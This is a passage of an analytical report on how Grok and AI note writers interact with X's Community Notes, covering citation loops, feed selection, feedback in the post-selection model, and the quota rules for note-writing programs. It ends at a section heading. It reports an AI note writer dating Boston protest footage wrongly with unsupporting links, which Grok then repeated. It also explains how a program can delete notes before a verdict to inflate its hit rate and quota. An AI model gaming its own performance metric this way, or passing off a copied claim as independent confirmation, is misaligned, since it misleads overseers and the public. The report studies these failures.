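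AI products differ in which sources they cite most. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search products and found that Google's AI search cited Reddit more than any other site. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, Perplexity cited Wikipedia 2,919 times and Reddit 1,642 times, while Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times. The totals depend on how many conversations the collection holds for each chatbot, but they show that Grok's main source is the platform on which it answers.

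These counts are only a rough guide to influence. Liu and colleagues point to earlier research in which AI search products read pages without citing them, and cited pages that contributed little to the answer.

Training is the slowest route and the hardest to trace. X lists the material it may share with xAI for training unless the user opts out: public posts, data about them such as reposts, and users' exchanges with Grok. Those exchanges include Grok's answers, which can therefore become training data for later versions. Notes and ratings are not on the list, although X publishes both for anyone to download. When an AI repeats something it learned in training, it has no source to link to, so the user cannot tell whether the claim came from a police report, a volunteer or an earlier chatbot.

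### Whether Grok reads Community Notes

In May 2025 xAI published the standing instructions, or prompts, that it gives Grok. A copy on a Chinese developer site, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), contains four of these prompts, none of which mentions Community Notes. The prompt for the bot that replies on X supplies the user's question and an "analysis" of the post. It instructs Grok to treat the results in the analysis as a first internet search and not as its own beliefs. But xAI did not show how Grok produces the analysis, and a Community Note could be included at that stage.

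Grok has cited Community Notes as a source at least once. During protests in Los Angeles in 2025, a user asked it about a photo of bricks that was circulating as evidence about the demonstrations. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Grok answered that the photo came from a Malaysian building supplier, "as confirmed by community notes" and by professional fact-checkers. A language model can cite a source it has not accessed, so this answer alone is weak evidence that Grok drew on the notes.

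A mistake that Grok made in October 2025 is better evidence. On the 18th, the television channel MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a large "No Kings" protest against President Trump in Boston. One error about that footage then came to look like several sources in agreement:

1. An AI note writer proposed a note on a post that contained the footage. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identifies the program as Zesty Walnut Grackle. Its note dated the video to a protest in 2017 and gave three links, none of which supported that date.
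2. Raters did not approve the note. A screenshot in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) shows it with the label "Not shown on X. Needs ratings".
3. Grok repeatedly told users that the footage was from 2017. Thomas Copeland, who covered the case for BBC Verify, writes that this claim "appears to have been sourced" from the note.
4. Influencers circulated screenshots of the note and of Grok's answers as evidence against the protesters. Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of passing off a video from 2017 as new, as PolitiFact (2025) reported.

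The note, Grok's answer and the senator's post could look like three separate sources, but all three probably went back to one program's mistake. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025) adds that there were no "multiple fact-checks" dating the video to 2017, and that the community note Grok referred to was only this proposed one.

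None of these accounts establishes how Grok got the note. It may have read a screenshot or a post that repeated the claim. Either way, Grok's answers gave the general public a claim from a note that the raters had not approved.

Grok eventually corrected itself and began citing BBC Verify after a BBC Verify journalist posted about the video on X. Grok's use of recent posts, which probably led to the error, therefore also helped correct it.

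### Questions come before approved notes

Boston is unlikely to be an isolated case, because when a user asks Grok about a post, an unapproved note is available far more often than an approved one. The figures come from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which used a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 in which users tagged Grok and wrote a phrase such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 questions. Wack and Warren dropped posts that were no longer available and posts that were themselves replies, which rarely get notes. They matched the remaining 36,675 questions, which concerned 29,294 posts, with the Community Notes data of 1 October 2026.

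| | Posts | Share of all 29,294 |
|---|---|---|
| No note of any kind | 24,729 | 84.4% |
| At least one note written | 4,565 | 15.6% |
| A note written before the first question | about 2,080 | 7.1% |
| A note on display in the October data | 968 | 3.3% |
| That note on display before the first question | 55 | 0.2% |

Only 5.7% of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before the first question. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. So when Grok first answered, it could rarely have copied an approved note on the same post, though it could have read approved notes on other posts making the same claim. Posts that already had a note in some form outnumbered those with one on display by almost 40 to 1.

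The figure of 55 excludes notes that X displayed for a while and then withdrew. But the sample includes only one question in ten, so for some posts the first question came earlier than the first one sampled.

Grok's answers seldom make clear what they are based on. Only 30.4% named a source or linked to one, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Wack and Warren, who used the language model Claude to sort the answers, recorded whether Grok named a source but not which one, so their data cannot show how often the source was a note.

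### Approved notes can only object

Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts, and 51.4% of these verdicts were "true". Approved notes don't meet this demand for confirmation. Volunteers can write notes that confirm a post, but X's code excludes them from helpful status regardless of their ratings. In the sample, volunteers wrote 2,981 confirming notes, 27.3% of all notes. X displayed none of them, although they received a higher share of "helpful" votes (60.6%) than notes that called a post misleading (50.0%). These are raw shares of votes, not helpfulness scores. X's documentation mentions a plan to make confirming notes eligible for helpful status.

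An AI that consults displayed notes therefore learns something from a note but almost nothing from the lack of one. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are correct, 51.4% of these posts were true, compared with 52.8% of those without a displayed note. If an AI endorsed every post that lacked a note, almost half of the posts it endorsed would be false.

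Even a displayed note doesn't always mean the post is false. The sample contained 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. In 57.3% of them, the volunteers disputed the central claim, so either they or Grok was wrong. But in 37.4%, they objected to the framing, added context, pointed out that the claim was outdated, or corrected a detail. An AI that summarizes such a note as "false" misrepresents both the post and the note.

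It is uncertain how closely Grok's verdicts match the truth. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check 600 of the cases. Among the claims it could settle, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They also cite work by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings, slightly below the 59.3% agreement among fact-checkers. That work used three categories instead of two, which makes agreement harder. But Wack and Warren warn that agreement between two AIs overstates accuracy if both err in the same direction, and Grok and Perplexity search much the same web.

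### Counting one piece of evidence twice

Suppose a reader thinks the post about burglaries is equally likely to be misleading or fair. A note labels it misleading, and notes like this one are right 80% of the time. The odds that the post is misleading are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Then Grok also labels the post misleading, and Grok is right 80% of the time too when it does its own research.

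If the two verdicts are independent, the reader can multiply their odds, 4 to 1 each, to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If Grok got its verdict from the note, its answer adds no evidence and the probability is still 80%. A reader who mistakes the copy for a second opinion thinks the chance of error is 6% when it is 20%.

Partial copying falls in between. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which Grok repeats the note, and suppose it researches the matter itself in the others. When the two agree that the post is misleading, the odds are

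$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{c+0.8\,(1-c)}{c+0.2\,(1-c)}$$

The first fraction is the evidence from the note. The second is the evidence that Grok's agreement adds, and it shrinks to 1 as copying becomes universal.

| How often Grok repeats the note | Odds that the post is misleading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| In a quarter of cases | 8.5 to 1 | 89% |
| In half of cases | 6 to 1 | 86% |
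| Always | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a $c$ of one quarter removes more than 60% of what the second verdict seemed to add to the odds. The reader needs to know $c$ to correct for this, but nobody has measured it for Grok and Community Notes.

The error compounds in a loop. For example, a volunteer might write a note based on Grok's answer, Grok might give a more confident answer after reading the note, and another volunteer might cite that new answer. If each counts the previous statement as new evidence, the odds that the claim is true appear to rise from 4:1 to 16:1, 64:1 and then 256:1. After four statements the claim seems 99.6% certain, although only the first involved looking at the police figures.

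The same thing can happen on the web without any notes. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the pages that the four chatbots cited through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. These pages may be accurate, and the study did not trace where their content came from. But if an AI wrote one from an article that the chatbot also cites, the two citations amount to one source.

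Long lists of citations are therefore less reassuring than they look. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Grok cited an average of 52 sources per question, compared with about 13 for ChatGPT and 10 for Perplexity. The team also published posts about a concept it had made up, and eight of the ten products cited them within a week. Everything those products could find about the concept came from that one team.

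### The Los Angeles vote count

Retrieval has a further weakness in the first hours of a news story, when the rumour is online and the correction is not. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes such a case. On the night after the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed added a batch of results in two steps. The first step added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass. The second, sixty seconds later, added the votes for the group that included the conservative challenger, Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two steps, and posts with millions of views claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes. Across both steps, Pratt received 21,870 votes and Bass received 12,850.

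According to DiResta, Grok first called the result anomalous but allowed that the data "might be incomplete", and it contradicted the rumour only once corrections were available. Some users left out that caveat. One proposed note consisted of a claim that Grok "says the post is correct", and raters rejected it.

X's tool for Collaborative Notes made a subtler mistake. Its note confirmed that a batch without votes for Pratt had appeared, citing NBC News and Wikipedia, and the tool later revised it. News sites had briefly displayed those numbers because of the delay in the Associated Press feed. The same delay had produced both the screenshot and the news pages, although they looked like separate confirmations.

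DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The writers corrected the claim in 51 of them, often linking to the county's official results, and defended it in eight. Nearly all the notes had plenty of ratings, but none reached helpful status because the raters could not agree. An answer bot that used only displayed notes would therefore have found no correction. If it had also read proposed notes, it would have found far more that corrected the claim than defended it, but reading a proposed note seems to have misled Grok in Boston.

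The two cases differ in where the notes' links led, not in the notes' status or number. The Los Angeles links led to official vote counts, while the Boston links led to pages that did not support the claim. An AI gains more from following a note's links than from adopting its verdict. If it cites the county's figures instead of the note, readers can also see that its answer and the note are not separate evidence.

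### When the AI is the source

Following the links helps only if they lead to sources outside the loop between AI answers and crowdsourced notes. *GitSearch* (2026), which presents a program for drafting notes, includes an example where they don't. In July 2025 a user posted that Grok had found no record of Donald Trump ever using the word "cenigma". Another user proposed a note saying that Trump had used it, citing a different conversation with Grok. The drafting program then listed that conversation among the reasons to doubt the post. Grok was thus the source for both the claim and this rebuttal. Two other proposed notes cited search results and video footage instead.

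Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, cites text generated by Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) counted 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X, and another 232 to Grok's account there. The paper calls this "LLM auto-citogenesis": users prompt a language model to produce text, and the same model or a closely related one then cites that text in a reference work.

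The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, uses one of these citations to support a statement that the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal had affected public trust in Belgian institutions. The link leads to a chat in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's answer ended with a note that some of the material was solid and some speculative. The encyclopedia article includes the claim and the footnote but omits this warning, and an AI that finds the article in a web search can cite it as another source.

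## How questions to AI influence which posts get checked

Human volunteers may write a note on any post, but AI note writers choose from feeds that X compiles using signs that users doubt a post. Asking Grok whether a post is true is one such sign, so these questions help determine which posts the AI writers can choose and, in turn, what the crowd sees.

### Four feeds, one inside another

Miller and colleagues describe explicit signals, which are note requests, and implicit signals, which X infers from other behaviour, such as questions to Grok. One implicit signal puts a post in the largest feed. One note request moves it into the next largest, and several requests move it into the two smallest. X weighs each request partly by how the user's earlier requests turned out.

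| Feed (June 2026) | Signal needed | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Coverage of posts with a helpful human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | several requests | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | several requests | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | one request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | one implicit signal | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

The last column uses human volunteers for comparison. They can write notes on posts outside the feeds, so the posts where their notes were rated helpful give some idea of what a feed should contain.

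Implicit signals speed up the feed more than they widen its coverage. The XXL feed has almost four times as many posts as the XL feed, but its coverage is only 3.1 percentage points higher. Its median post is about three hours old, compared with nearly nine in the XL feed, and a tenth of its posts arrive within nine minutes of publication. Some of this age difference may arise because the XXL feed also includes posts on which nobody ever requests a note. Still, an early question under the burglary post could lead a program to it well before anyone requests a note.

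Few AI note writers can use this head start, because to see the XXL feed, a writer must have earned at least 100 more "helpful" than "not helpful" statuses in the past 90 days. AI note writers other than the Community Writer, which X's Community Notes team runs, wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the two smallest feeds. Questions to Grok therefore mainly influence which posts the Community Writer checks. Over four weeks, its first attempt at a note earned "helpful" status on 3,501 posts, of which 946 (27%) came from the XXL feed. Miller and colleagues do not report how many of those 946 posts entered the feed because of a question to Grok and how many because of another implicit signal.

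Most questions don't lead to a note, and those that do tend to be about popular posts. In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, the 15.6% of posts that received any note had 33.6% of the likes.

### Requests matter more to programs than to people

Explicit requests have existed since mid-2024. In *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026) compared 558,190 requests with the same number of notes from the year to May 2025. The average request concerned a post with 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for the average note. English posts drew 75.6% of requests but only 56.5% of notes, while French posts drew 1.5% of requests and 6.0% of notes. A program that works from requests will therefore tend to cover famous accounts and English posts, and will miss some of what volunteers find for themselves.

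In that period, X showed requests only to "top writers", volunteers whose notes had often been rated helpful. This let Pilarski and Pröllochs compare top writers with other volunteers on the same post, before and after the requests became visible. They estimate that seeing the requests raised top writers' rate of writing notes by 32% (95% confidence interval: 6% to 64%).

The alerts had a small overall effect, mainly because requests accumulated slowly. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 98,685 English posts with at least five requests, the number that then triggered an alert. The median post took 13.4 hours to collect five requests, but the median note appeared after 8.2 hours. The researchers estimate that only about 12% of the requested posts received a note because of the alert. The alerts did change which posts top writers chose. Their notes on political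 posts had 28.7% higher odds of following an alert than their notes on other posts.

Requests encouraged human writers to check a post, but most of them had already found it. AI note writers find posts only through the feeds. As AI programs write a larger share of notes, requests and questions to Grok have more influence on which posts get checked.

### A model that predicts the crowd's approval

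The Community Writer does not research all 24,389 posts that reach the XXL feed each day. A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, first estimates how likely each post is to end up with a helpful note. According to Miller and colleagues, its inputs fall into three groups:

- **Engagement:** reposts, replies, likes, quotes, bookmarks and views, both as raw counts and relative to the post's age and views.
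- **Author:** followers, posting history, verification, whether the account is a known parody, and how many notes the author's earlier posts received and what became of them.
- **Post:** its text in numerical form, language, age, time of day, and whether it includes images or video.

The model is trained on posts that have appeared in the feeds. It learns to predict whether a post got a helpful note from any writer, human or AI.

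The Community Writer switches the model off for the Small feed, where demand is strongest. In the XXL feed, the model passes only 17.1% of posts, and coverage of posts with a helpful human note falls from 73.4% to 55.8%. The model therefore discards about five posts in six but loses about a quarter of the posts that volunteers successfully corrected. After filtering, these corrected posts are about 4.5 times as common as before.

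The model also tends to select posts that many people see. The 17.1% of posts that pass account for 72% of the XXL feed's views. Miller and colleagues intend this, because a note on an obscure post would take up volunteers' time but rarely get the ten or so ratings it needs to be displayed.

If the Community Writer rejects a very new post, it evaluates the post again after 45 minutes, but only 7.8% pass the second time. An explicit request helps more, because it moves the post to the XL feed, where the model is less strict. After filtering, the XL feed covers 64.9% of posts with a helpful human note, compared with 55.8% for the XXL feed. Every post in the XL feed also qualifies for the XXL feed, so some of these posts must have failed there and passed after a request. If a question to Grok leads to nothing, a formal request can still get the post checked.

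### Why a post without a note proves little

Statisticians speak of *selective labels* when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't tell from its records when it has turned down a reliable borrower.

The Notable Post Model has a similar problem. A post gets the label "no" if it was accurate and needed no correction, but also if it was misleading and nobody wrote a note on it, or if its note split the raters. An accurate post that thousands of people wanted confirmed also gets a "no", because X doesn't display confirming notes. The bank at least knows that it has no repayment data on the people it refused, whereas the model is trained to treat a missing note as a negative result.

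This does no harm if the model is only meant to predict where a note will succeed, as Miller and colleagues describe it. It becomes a problem when X retrains the model on results that the model influenced. If the model rejects a misleading post and nobody else writes a note, the post can enter the next training set as an example of a post that got no helpful note, which makes the rejection look correct.

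When Miller and colleagues test the model, they avoid this circularity by counting only notes from other writers. But the training label also includes the Community Writer's own successes.

### How a small difference between topics can grow

Suppose every post in a feed is about either celebrities or local elections. In each round of training, 200 posts on each topic are misleading, and any of them would get a helpful note if somebody wrote one, so the two topics deserve equal attention. By chance, the first training data contain 105 helpful notes on celebrities and 95 on elections.

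Writers have time for 200 notes a round. Human volunteers split their notes evenly between the topics, while the AI writers split theirs in proportion to the squares of the previous round's totals. Squaring is a simple way to represent a filter that passes only the highest-scoring posts, because such a filter turns a small lead in the scores into a larger lead among the posts that pass. All these numbers are invented.

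| Round | AI writes all notes | AI writes 60% | AI writes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 105 and 95 | 105 and 95 | 105 and 95 |
| 1 | 110 and 90 | 106 and 94 | 104 and 96 |
| 2 | 120 and 80 | 107 and 93 | 103 and 97 |
| 3 | 138 and 62 | 109 and 91 | 103 and 97 |
| 4 | 166 and 34 | 110 and 90 | 102 and 98 |
| 5 | 192 and 8 | 112 and 88 | 102 and 98 |
| Eventually | 200 and 0 | 145 and 55 | 100 and 100 |

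If AI writes every note, elections almost disappear from the record within five rounds. The model's predictions appear to keep improving because election posts do get hardly any helpful notes.

Squaring roughly doubles a small percentage difference, but only the AI-written notes reflect the doubling, so each round multiplies a small gap by about twice the AI's share of the notes. That multiplier is 2, 1.2 and 0.8 in the three columns. The gap grows if the multiplier is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, just as forecasts run away when the response strength is above 1 and settle when it is below. If the AI writers followed the previous totals in proportion, without squaring, the gap would never grow. The totals would stay at 105 and 95 if AI wrote every note, and the gap would shrink otherwise.

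The Community Writer alone produces 52% of the helpful notes on X, slightly above the tipping point in this example. Nobody has measured how strongly the real filter magnifies differences between topics, so this figure is not evidence that X has passed its own tipping point. The Notable Post Model also has no direct input for a post's topic and can infer it only from the text and other clues.

Human notes do the most to limit the feedback loop, both in the example and on X. Volunteers may note any post, including those the model rejected, and their successful notes count towards the post's label. Among posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 30% had no AI-proposed note. But the model trains only on posts from the feeds, and 26.6% of the posts with a helpful human note never entered any feed, so the notes on those posts don't affect its training. Human notes would also limit the loop less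 if volunteers wrote fewer of them or lost interest in the same topics that the model selected less often.

Explicit requests also limit the feedback loop, because the model does not filter the Small feed. X could limit it further by letting through a random sample of rejected posts. The model rejects about 20,200 posts a day from the XXL feed and passes about 4,200. Passing 1% of the rejected posts would add around 200 a day, and the results would show what the model had been missing. Random selection would not help with posts on which raters disagree, because their label stays "no" regardless of how many notes people write.

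### Where the gaps in coverage arise

On 21 October 2026, thirteen days before the US midterm elections, the watchdog NewsGuard reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false posts about the vote that NewsGuard had identified. Only 13 of the posts carried a note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), which implies a sample of about 188. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) gives the percentage as a share of posts, not of separate claims, and adds that the posts spreading 23 of 27 falsehoods went unflagged.

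NewsGuard collected these posts while the feeds were in use, but a post may lack a note for several reasons. Perhaps no one selected it, or writers proposed notes and the raters couldn't agree. The second explanation is realistic for elections, as DiResta showed with the rumour about the Los Angeles vote count.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) measured the rating stage separately in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They analysed 1.88 million notes written before March 2025 and compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

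| Election | Election notes that became helpful | All notes that became helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation reached 39%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the shortfall to the bridging algorithm, which requires agreement between opposing sides even when one side disputes plain facts. The comparison includes only notes that had already been written, so the choice of which posts to check cannot explain the difference. The data also end six months before X accepted the first AI note writer.

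X's incentives for raters may also contribute. A volunteer's *Rating Impact* score rises when their votes match a note's eventual status. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that, after X introduced this score, notes on controversial subjects were less likely to be rated helpful than other notes.

Sometimes a false post has no displayed note because nobody proposed one. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), from ISD, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined two sets of 50 widely seen false posts from 2024. Of the posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 10% had a displayed note, and half of the others had a proposed note that was never displayed. Of the posts about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July, just over 20% had a displayed note, but fewer than 15% of the others had even a proposed one. Most of the missing notes in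 the second set were therefore due to a lack of writers, all of whom were human at the time.

Neither NewsGuard nor Bouchaud and Ramaciotti show that the feeds caused the gap, because NewsGuard's count doesn't separate selection from rating, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study predates the feeds. Both kinds of gap existed before AI note writers.

Failures at the rating stage could nevertheless lead the Notable Post Model to select fewer of an author's later posts for checking. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 3% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes had one rated helpful, as did fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account. The model uses the author's record as an input, so unless other inputs outweighed it, the Community Writer would examine fewer of both accounts' future posts, whether true or false. X has published the training code, so outsiders could test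 for this effect by comparing how often the model passes political and non-political posts that experts consider equally misleading.

### Organised questions and requests

If questions and requests decide what AI note writers see, a group could coordinate its questions and requests to direct attention at its opponents' posts. The number of people needed would depend on a post's views. Under the rules that Pilarski and Pröllochs reconstructed for 2024 and 2025, top writers saw an alert only after a post had at least four requests, and at least one for every 25,000 views. Four people were therefore enough for a post with up to 100,000 views, while a post with 4.8 million views, the average for requests, needed about 190.

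Influencers have mobilised followers against notes. De la Fuente and colleagues describe one with more than 100,000 followers who called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured" weather event and then asked followers to vote down the note on that claim. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals in 2024, and half of the posts involved no longer have a visible note. These appeals were about ratings rather than requests, and Pilarski and Pröllochs leave open whether some requests are coordinated too.

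A campaign of requests would achieve less than a campaign of votes, because votes can remove a note, while requests only bring a post to a writer's attention. A hostile note would still need approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. Requests are more likely to do harm by delaying checks on other posts. The Community Writer takes the newest post in each queue first, so if it had a backlog, a burst of newly flagged posts could push older ones further back.

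X limits daily note requests and charges for asking Grok under posts, which makes such campaigns harder and more expensive. According to X's guide to note requests, the limit may rise when a user's requests lead to helpful notes and fall when people disagree that the posts needed one. This rule can also penalise honest users. Raters will often disagree about whether false election claims need notes, so someone who keeps requesting them may have their limit lowered.

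## AI programs that write the notes

When an AI note writer receives a post from a feed, it has to decide whether the post needs a note and what to write. X regulates these programs with an entry test and a daily quota. Both reward programs for writing notes that raters tend to approve, without directly checking whether the notes are true.

### The entry test and the quota

Anyone can register a program under an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and does not already belong to a Community Notes contributor. At first the program writes practice notes, which collect no ratings. Miller and colleagues describe three automatic checks on the 50 most recent of these:

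- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A small language model called ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that earned helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

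X trained ClaimOpinion on the statuses of earlier notes and the reasons raters ticked, so past votes affect a program before anyone has rated its work. The link check confirms only that a page exists, so the Boston protest note could have passed it even though none of its three links supported its date.

Of the 65 accounts that had started the test by June 2026, only five failed by falling short on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but proposed no notes. The other 32 passed and proposed notes to raters, and 19 of them were still active.

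After the test, a program's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful notes} - \text{not helpful notes}}{\text{all notes counted}}$$

X calculates this over the past 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the better result. The 14-day figure leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so that X doesn't penalize programs for writing about posts that few people see.

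| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises in a straight line between these points. A new program starts at ten notes a day, and any program drops to two if eight of its last ten verdicts went against it. The formula does not apply to human writers. On comparable notes, they average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%, which would earn a program the minimum of five notes a day.

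The steep rise gives operators a reason to avoid divisive subjects. If hit rates matched the helpful rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found around the 2024 US election, a program that wrote only about the election could propose 28 notes a day, while one that wrote about any subject could propose 191. The comparison is rough, since both rates come from an earlier period and don't account for "not helpful" verdicts.

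### One post through the Community Writer

Suppose the burglary post has passed the Community Writer's first filter, the Notable Post Model. According to Miller and colleagues, the program then takes these steps.

1. Two versions of Grok research the post on the web and on X, and each drafts up to three notes. Grok 4.20 works from detailed written instructions. CN Grok, the version trained on Community Notes data, also receives the links that users suggested most often when they requested a note. Either model can decline to write if the post isn't misleading or the evidence is too thin.
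2. ClaimOpinion, the scoring model from the entry test, picks the best draft from each version. The crowd signal here is again the statuses and ticked reasons of past notes.
3. The Helpfulness Rejector, a Grok model trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether raters will approve the draft. It is more lenient when more users have shown that they want a note, so it combines past verdicts with current demand.
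4. The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 100 recent notes that became helpful and 100 that raters rejected or that the program withdrew after poor ratings. All 200 are the Community Writer's own, because X publishes the statuses of other notes only after 48 hours.
5. If the post contains images or video, the Screenshot Rejector compares them with screenshots of the pages that the draft cites. This step uses no crowd signal.
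6. The program submits the note, and raters begin to vote. Every 60 seconds the Deletion Model reads the votes and ticked reasons, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and withdraws the note if it is unlikely to become helpful. It needs at least three ratings, and with only three or four it acts only when its prediction is very confident.

The Screenshot Rejector is the only filter dedicated to checking evidence. If a draft claims that footage is old, the cited page must contain exactly the same footage. Applied correctly, that rule would have stopped the Boston note. The burglary post has no images, so the rule wouldn't help there, and the drafting models and the filters that predict approval would have to catch a wrong police figure.

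The filters discard most of what the models write. Over four weeks in June 2026, the program wrote about 240,000 drafts, counting second attempts and revisions, and submitted about 40,000 of them, or one in six, for rating. Raters found about 3,600 of the submitted notes helpful, or about 9%.

Deletion gives early raters a lot of influence. If the first three people to rate the burglary note dislike it, it may be deleted before anyone else can rate it. Miller and colleagues defend early deletion as a way to save volunteers' time.

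Deleting a note before its verdict also protects the program's quota. The note still counts as a submission, but it can no longer receive a not helpful verdict, which would be subtracted from the hit rate. If a program has 100 well-rated notes, of which 15 become helpful and eight not helpful, its hit rate is 7%, which allows 29 notes a day. If it deletes those eight before the verdict, its hit rate rises to at least 15%, which allows 200 or more. Only established programs can do this systematically, because X shows live ratings only to writers whose record would also admit them to the XXL feed.

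### What X reports for June 2026

Miller and colleagues run the system whose results they report. They found that the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. Among posts where both the Community Writer and someone else had an undeleted note, the Community Writer's note came first on 60%.

These shares imply that all other writers together needed almost four times as many ratings for each helpful note. Some of that difference comes from the design, because a note that disappears after three votes can't collect more ratings. The study also doesn't adjust for what each writer spends or which feeds it uses.

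The evidence that the Community Writer's notes are better is weaker. Among notes with enough ratings for a fair comparison, it had the highest share of helpful ones, but its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). *Briefing* (DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman, 2026) put the helpful share of X's AI notes at about 9% when deleted notes are included. That matched the share for other leading AI writers and was lower than the share for some of the most prolific humans. The Community Writer does better than the average writer, but much of its dominance comes from writing so many notes.

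With that volume, the combined number of human and AI notes that became helpful each day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. Yet most of the false midterm posts in NewsGuard's October count had no note, and The Straits Times reported that these included claims promoted by X's owner, Elon Musk.

### An outside program on the same posts

The best independent test is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), in which two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A version of Grok gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. The program did not check existing notes. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient.

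The AI program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. About half of the posts had both AI and human notes. Li and Bakker used the scoring formula's rater factor to divide the raters into three groups.

| Raters | Average share of helpful votes, AI notes | Average share of helpful votes, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
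| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, although the difference was only half as large on the right as on the left. Only 13.07% of the AI notes earned helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes, even though one would expect the bridging algorithm to reward notes that all three groups preferred.

Part of the explanation is that the AI notes had less exposure. The AI program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so where both kinds of note existed, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. About ten ratings were required, and 30% of the AI notes failed to reach that minimum, compared with 14% of the human notes. This probably matters more than the explanation Li and Bakker point to, which is that the formula's penalty on large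 values lowers the scores of notes with few votes. In the 2022 formula, that penalty takes less than 1% off a score based on 22 votes divided evenly between the two sides.

The gap shrinks or disappears when the comparison allows for exposure:

| Notes compared | AI notes that became helpful | Human notes that became helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
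| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The last row is the most informative. A note that goes on display may attract more ratings because more people see it, so requiring a minimum number of ratings can favour notes that have already succeeded. Matching notes by the time of writing avoids this problem, but it leaves only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones. On that evidence, AI and human notes written at about the same time succeed about equally often.

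Direct comparisons also suggest a small difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases. In the remaining cases, the AI note was rated higher 54.4% of the time. Li and Bakker also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes averaged 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. But when they compared X's own scores and gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46.4% of the time, which is too close to half to show a difference either way.

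### Why success among notes with a verdict misleads

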